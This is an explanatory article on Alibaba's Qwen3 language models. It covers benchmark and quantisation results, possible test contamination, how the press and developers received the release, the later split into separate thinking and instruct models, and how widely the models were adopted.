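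The research group Epoch AI rates Qwen3 less favourably on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (Jul 2025)*, which compares that later model with others, gives Alibaba's model of 28 April 2025 a score of 138. The model's 71% on GPQA-Diamond is consistent with it being the flagship. Epoch AI gives o1 143, Gemini 2.5 Pro 145 and o3 147, and estimates that the frontier was rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, Qwen3 was about six months behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and eight behind o3. This is probably a rough estimate, because Epoch AI lists few results for the April model.

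Results vary a lot between tests. On ForecastBench, which scores predictions of future events, the April model got 63.7, almost the same as the 63.8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's June version. On WeirdML, where models write machine-learning programs for unusual data, the April model got 37% and Gemini got 54%.

Aider, an open-source coding assistant, runs a leaderboard that ranks models on programming exercises in several languages. In May 2025 the flagship scored 59.6% with thinking off, between R1 at 56.9% and o1 at 61.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9%. Artificial Analysis placed it at about the same level, and the score is good for a model answering without reasoning.

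Factual recall was a clear weakness. Alibaba later reported that the April flagship, with thinking off, scored 12.2% on SimpleQA, a set of short questions with a single correct answer, against 40.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. This fits the model's losses on knowledge tests, and it matters to anyone using the model without a search tool.

Later Qwen3 models are easy to confuse with the April ones. For example, Epoch AI's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct (Jul 2025)* reports the July model's score of 11% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual puzzles. Scores on Artificial Analysis' index are also hard to compare over time, because it replaced some of the tests with harder ones, as *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 235B A22B (Reasoning)* now gives the April flagship an estimated 9, down from 62, although the model itself didn't get worse.

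### Quantised models

These scores are for models at or near full precision, but many people who run Qwen3 at home use smaller, quantised copies. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much quality the models lose under several standard compression methods. It measured general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and how well the models predicted ordinary text.

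With AWQ, a method that protects the most important weights, the 8B base model's score on the knowledge test MMLU changed as follows:

| Bits per parameter | 16 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 76.7 | 76.6 | 73.8 | 57.7 | 24.8 |

Each question has four options, so the model's score at 2 bits was about what random guessing would give. Larger models lost less accuracy. At 4 bits with another method, GPTQ, the finished 14B model's MMLU score fell by about 1% and the 0.6B model's by about 10%.

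Qwen3 also seems to lose more from rounding than an older model of similar size. Rounding to 3 bits raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.4 to 23.8 for Qwen3-8B-Base, but only from 9.2 to 11.6 for Llama 3 8B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that more thorough pre-training leaves fewer redundant parameters, so rounding destroys more of what the model has learned. That is plausible, but comparing two models can't establish it.

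For most users, 8 bits is safe and 4 bits is a reasonable compromise except on the smallest models. But the study didn't include AIME or programming problems. Small errors could build up over thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the loss in thinking mode may be larger than these tests show.

### Had the models seen the questions?

A high score means less if the test questions were in the training data, a problem known as contamination. Yang and colleagues write that they removed examples suspected of being too similar to their validation questions. But they describe this step only for the first stage of post-training, not for the pre-training text, where copies of public benchmarks are most likely to appear.

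Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the previous generation, was almost certainly trained on many of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems published after Qwen2.5-Math-7B was released, its rate fell to zero.

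This is a reason to suspect that Qwen3 had memorised them, but it isn't proof. Alibaba used Qwen2.5-Math to write some of Qwen3's training text, which could therefore have included problems that the older model had memorised. For this reason, the MATH-500 scores are probably the least trustworthy in Alibaba's tables. They also do little to distinguish the leading models, since all of them scored above 96.

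AIME offers a rough check for contamination, because the 2025 exam had been public for less than three months when Qwen3 came out. The flagship scored 4.2 points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while Gemini dropped by 5.3 points and R1 by 9.8. If Qwen3 had memorised much of the 2024 exam but not the 2025 one, its score should have dropped unusually far, and it didn't. However, R1 came out before the 2025 exam took place and can't have trained on it, whereas Qwen3 could have. Alibaba hasn't disclosed when Qwen3's training data ends, so the AIME scores can't rule out contamination. The independent reruns can't either, because a model that has memorised an answer will give it to any tester.

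By November 2026, the best scores Epoch AI listed were 97% on GPQA-Diamond and 100% on its mock AIME, so these tests could no longer distinguish between the leading models.

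## How did the press and developers respond, and what happened next?

Journalists mostly covered Qwen3 as a competitive move, and few quoted anyone outside Alibaba. Developers could download the models and try them within hours, so their reactions are better evidence of what the models were like.

### News coverage

Ding, writing for Bloomberg, described the release as part of the race that DeepSeek had started, and linked Alibaba's focus on AI to its recovery from years of trouble after its co-founder Jack Ma clashed with the Communist Party. Reuters' *Alibaba unveils advanced Qwen 3 AI as Chinese tech rivalry intensifies* (2025) focused on competition within China, where the search company Baidu had released two models the previous Friday. SiliconANGLE presented Chinese open models as a threat to American companies. A topic about the release reached number nine on the Chinese social network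 Weibo, with 4.6 million views, according to Dao Insights.

Ding, Reuters and SiliconANGLE quoted no independent experts. They had little time to find any, since SiliconANGLE published within six hours of the release and Ding within eight. *Alibaba introduces open-source AI model with hybrid reasoning* (2025), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, stayed closest to Alibaba's press release and copied its list of uses, from smart glasses to autonomous vehicles, almost word for word.

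According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), Alibaba said Qwen3 cut deployment costs by up to 75% compared with DeepSeek-R1. That figure depends on how many chips R1 needs. If Qwen3 runs on four H20 chips and R1 on 16, the saving is 75%. But R1's weights take up about 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter and would just fit on eight H20s, which would reduce the saving to 50%.

The South China Morning Post quoted outsiders in an article that The Star's *Analysts* (2025) reprinted. Su Lian Jye of the research firm Omdia said that Chinese companies had significantly closed the gap with American ones. Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND expected China to match American models but saw a continuing US advantage in advanced chips. Neither comment was based on tests of Qwen3. The strongest praise in the article, that Qwen was the world's best open-source model, came from Alibaba Cloud's chief technology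 officer. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, as the article disclosed.

The German technology site heise online wrote that Qwen3 at least matched the largest rival models on Alibaba's benchmarks, but that this meant little in practice.

Some stories contained plain errors. TechNode (2025) credited OpenAI's o1 to 01.AI, a Chinese start-up. Ibon (2025), in *Forget ChatGPT?*, made a more important error, writing that the flagship 235B model was "not yet publicly available". Other accounts that drew on TechCrunch's launch-day article repeat the claim, so it probably started there.

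However, Qwen's launch post listed the 235B model among those it was releasing, and Alibaba announced that all eight models were available worldwide. A reporter who looked too early may have found nothing. AI News' *Qwen + Inference Engine are all you need?* (2025), an automated digest of online discussions, describes weights that appeared on ModelScope on 28 April and quickly vanished. In an early copy of the discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one user found the Hugging Face link broken and another replied that it was working. The claim may therefore have been true briefly around the announcement, but it was almost certainly out of date by the time most people read it.

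### A coordinated release

Alibaba's preparation first impressed developers. Software that runs language models has to support each new architecture, so people often can't use a new model until someone updates the software. Willison wrote that companies usually upload weights for one kind of hardware, typically Nvidia's, and wait for volunteers to do the rest.

Qwen had worked with almost all the popular projects for running models before the release. The developers of llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, had added support three weeks earlier. Work on support for MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, had started more than a month earlier. Ollama and LM Studio were ready for laptop users, as were vLLM and SGLang for people running servers. MindIE, which serves models on Huawei's Ascend chips, was also included. Willison had not seen any other model provider make this much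 effort.

Qwen also gave early access to people who make quantised versions. A Hacker News user reported that two of the best known, Unsloth and Bartowski, had said on Reddit that they received the weights before release. Unsloth had 58 Qwen3 items on Hugging Face ready for the launch, hidden from the public. Another user compared the launch to a worldwide film release.

Willison's one reservation was that Qwen had no partners offering the models through hosted APIs. Meta had arranged for Groq, Fireworks and Together to offer Llama 4 on its first day, though with some bugs. The lack of hosting probably mattered most for the 235B model, which few people could run themselves.

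Willison held off judging the models' quality after a few hours. He often tests new models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and the 32B model's attempt was mediocre.

### Qwen replaces Llama as the default

Lambert wrote in Interconnects that "for the time being, the default is Qwen" and that it had clearly displaced Llama for the first time.

Qwen3's timing helped, because Meta's Llama 4, released on 5 April, had met a muted reception. Willison thought one reason was that the models were too large for most home computers. The smaller of the two had 109 billion parameters, which take up about 55 GB even at 4 bits each. AI News also reported disappointment with the models' performance and a suspicion that something was wrong with the release. Meta had promoted a leaderboard score from a chat-tuned version it had not released.

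Qwen3 had the small models and reasoning mode that many Llama users were missing. Lambert warned that Llama would suddenly look relevant again if Meta released a reasoning model, possibly at its LlamaCon event the next day. Meta did not release one there. AI News' *Llama API is all you need?* found few surprises at the event, where the main news for developers was an API with a waiting list.

To Lambert, the Qwen3 models also seemed less robust than the best ones available, based on limited trials and other people's reports. Lambert suspected that distillation would make the smaller models very strong on benchmarks but less reliable on a wider range of tasks. Lambert was guessing before the technical report came out, and assumed that the smaller models had mostly trained on text from larger ones. They had also learned to match the larger models' predictions on text that the smaller models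 generated, which should make them somewhat more robust. Lambert didn't consider the problem unusual, since labs often get good benchmark scores first and then learn from users what they like.

Lambert also saw a commercial advantage in publishing weights. American companies worry about sending data to China, but a downloaded model is a list of numbers and can't send data anywhere. Open weights might therefore be the most effective way for Chinese companies to win American customers.

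### What users found

Many hobbyists were most excited about Qwen3-30B-A3B. One Hacker News user got about 34 tokens per second from it on a Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a high-end gaming card. Another estimated that it would run about ten times as fast as Qwen3-32B on the same hardware, in line with its smaller number of active parameters. On r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, a post about running it on a PC with 16 GB of memory and no graphics card got 310 points, according to AI News (2025). The model barely fits in that much memory even when it is stored at 4 bits per parameter.

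The most common complaint was that the models thought for too long. A Hacker News user who was building small software agents found that Qwen3-0.6B did better than Llama 3.2 3B, a model five times its size, but took six times as long. It did about as well as Google's Gemma 3 4B, which was five times as fast. After someone pointed out that thinking could be turned off, the user added that option and settled on Qwen3-4B as the default for ordinary steps.

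Some of this complaint was about a default setting, but Alibaba kept it. In August 2026, Willison (2026) made the same objection to a much newer model in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*.

Other users reported that the models got stuck. One asked the 30B-A3B for a script that builds an evolutionary tree, and it went straight into an endless loop. Others suspected Ollama's settings. By default, Ollama kept only a few thousand tokens and silently dropped the rest. A reasoning model can easily write more than that before it answers, so the question can be dropped while the model is still thinking. This would also explain why the same user saw the 32B model think at length and then recall the prompt incorrectly. Qwen later added a warning about Ollama's defaults to its GitHub page.

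Some early files were faulty too. Unsloth temporarily told people to use only its versions with 6 bits or more. One Hacker News user reported that the chat template, which formats a conversation for the model, was also broken in Qwen's official release. A bug involving the 4-bit 30B-A3B became the most active issue in the llama.cpp project, according to Weekly Project News. I would discount bad results from the first few days unless the user ran the model on Qwen's own website.

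Many users also tried their favourite puzzles, with inconsistent results. In one puzzle, a coin lies under a cup on a glass table, a mirror below shows heads, and the model must say which side faces up. Qwen3 gave some users the right answer, tails, and others the wrong one. Because the question has only two possible answers, a single attempt is very weak evidence of the model's ability.

The complaint about weak factual knowledge has more support. phil111, in *An Improvement, But Q3 30b Still Has Very Little General Knowledge*, a Hugging Face post, reported these scores on a personal test of broad knowledge:

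| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (April 2025) | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (July 2025) | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B | 74.6 or more |

phil111 blamed Alibaba for concentrating on mathematics, coding and science since Qwen2.5. This is one person's test, but the result agrees with the flagship's poor score on SimpleQA.

### Censorship

Willison raised the question of political censorship on Hacker News, but hadn't seen it cause any documented problems for people using Chinese models.

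Users who replied disagreed about censorship, and most of their specific examples came from DeepSeek. One user quoted DeepSeek-V3's answer that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, while ChatGPT described the arguments about Taiwan's status. Another thought the censorship was mainly in the website rather than the model, but a third had seen a small model refuse to answer when running on their own computer. Several people considered Llama or other American models more restrictive. One user had been blocked on a political question only once in months, but said they rarely asked any.

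That last comment probably explains why so few people complained. Someone who uses Qwen3 for programming would seldom notice political censorship, though it could matter a great deal in a history lesson or a news summary. The thread contains no measurements of Qwen3, and the only research Willison linked to was about an earlier Qwen model.

### The modes split in July

Less than three months after launch, Alibaba gave up on combining the two modes in its flagship. On 21 July 2025 it released Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, which only answers directly, and four days later a Thinking version, which always reasons first. It did the same for the 30B-A3B at the end of July and for the 4B on 6 August. The other five sizes didn't get new versions.

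Qwen wrote on X that, after talking with the community, it had decided to train the two kinds of model separately to get the best quality from each. This fits the drop in the 32B model's mathematics and coding scores during the later training stages. But the new models also had more training and a longer native context of 256K tokens, so it is unclear from their better results how much the split itself helped.

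Splitting the modes into separate models was less convenient, because anyone who wanted both had to run two models. Competition may have made quality more urgent. Willison (2025) listed Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 alongside the new Qwen models among the Chinese open models released that July. Qwen3.8-27B has both modes again.

### Adoption

Readers can learn almost nothing about Qwen3 from the figures in the launch coverage. Xinhua reported more than 300 million downloads, and Chen more than 100,000 derivative models on Hugging Face, but both numbers covered the whole Qwen family since 2023. In September 2025 Alibaba gave new totals of 600 million downloads and 170,000 derivatives, again for the whole family. Download counts also don't measure the number of users, because one company's servers may download the same model many times. China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI*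 (2025) reported 16 million users for ModelScope by the end of June 2025, but that site hosts many other developers' models.

According to a Hacker News user, the smallest Qwen3 model, the 0.6B, was the most downloaded on Hugging Face on launch day. Some people wanted to use it for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together. This can be faster than having the large model write them one at a time. One user reported that the 0.6B worked this way with the 32B and the 30B-A3B. Another tried several combinations and found that all of them slowed the large model down.

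Individual decisions to build on Qwen3 are better evidence. Lambert expected to use the models for research at Ai2 and thought the released base models would encourage others to try their own post-training. In October 2025 the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab post-trained the 8B base model to reproduce Alibaba's distillation method.

In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed national research programme, chose Qwen3-32B for a new version of Sea-Lion, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It had built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and on Gemma. The switch was a clear loss for Meta, because the programme could choose freely among open models.

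### Junyang Lin's departure

Junyang Lin, Qwen's technical lead, left in March 2026. Lin had been the team's most visible link to outside developers. Just before the launch, Lin had posted on X that the team might finish Qwen3 that night. Observers asked whether Alibaba would keep publishing its models' weights without Lin.

So far it has, at least for smaller models such as Qwen3.8-27B. Willison noted that this model improved on Qwen3.7-Plus by Alibaba's own benchmarks. Qwen3.7-Plus is a closed model that was one of the company's strongest in May.

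Alibaba has become more restrictive with its largest models, but it had already kept Qwen3-Max closed six months before Lin left.
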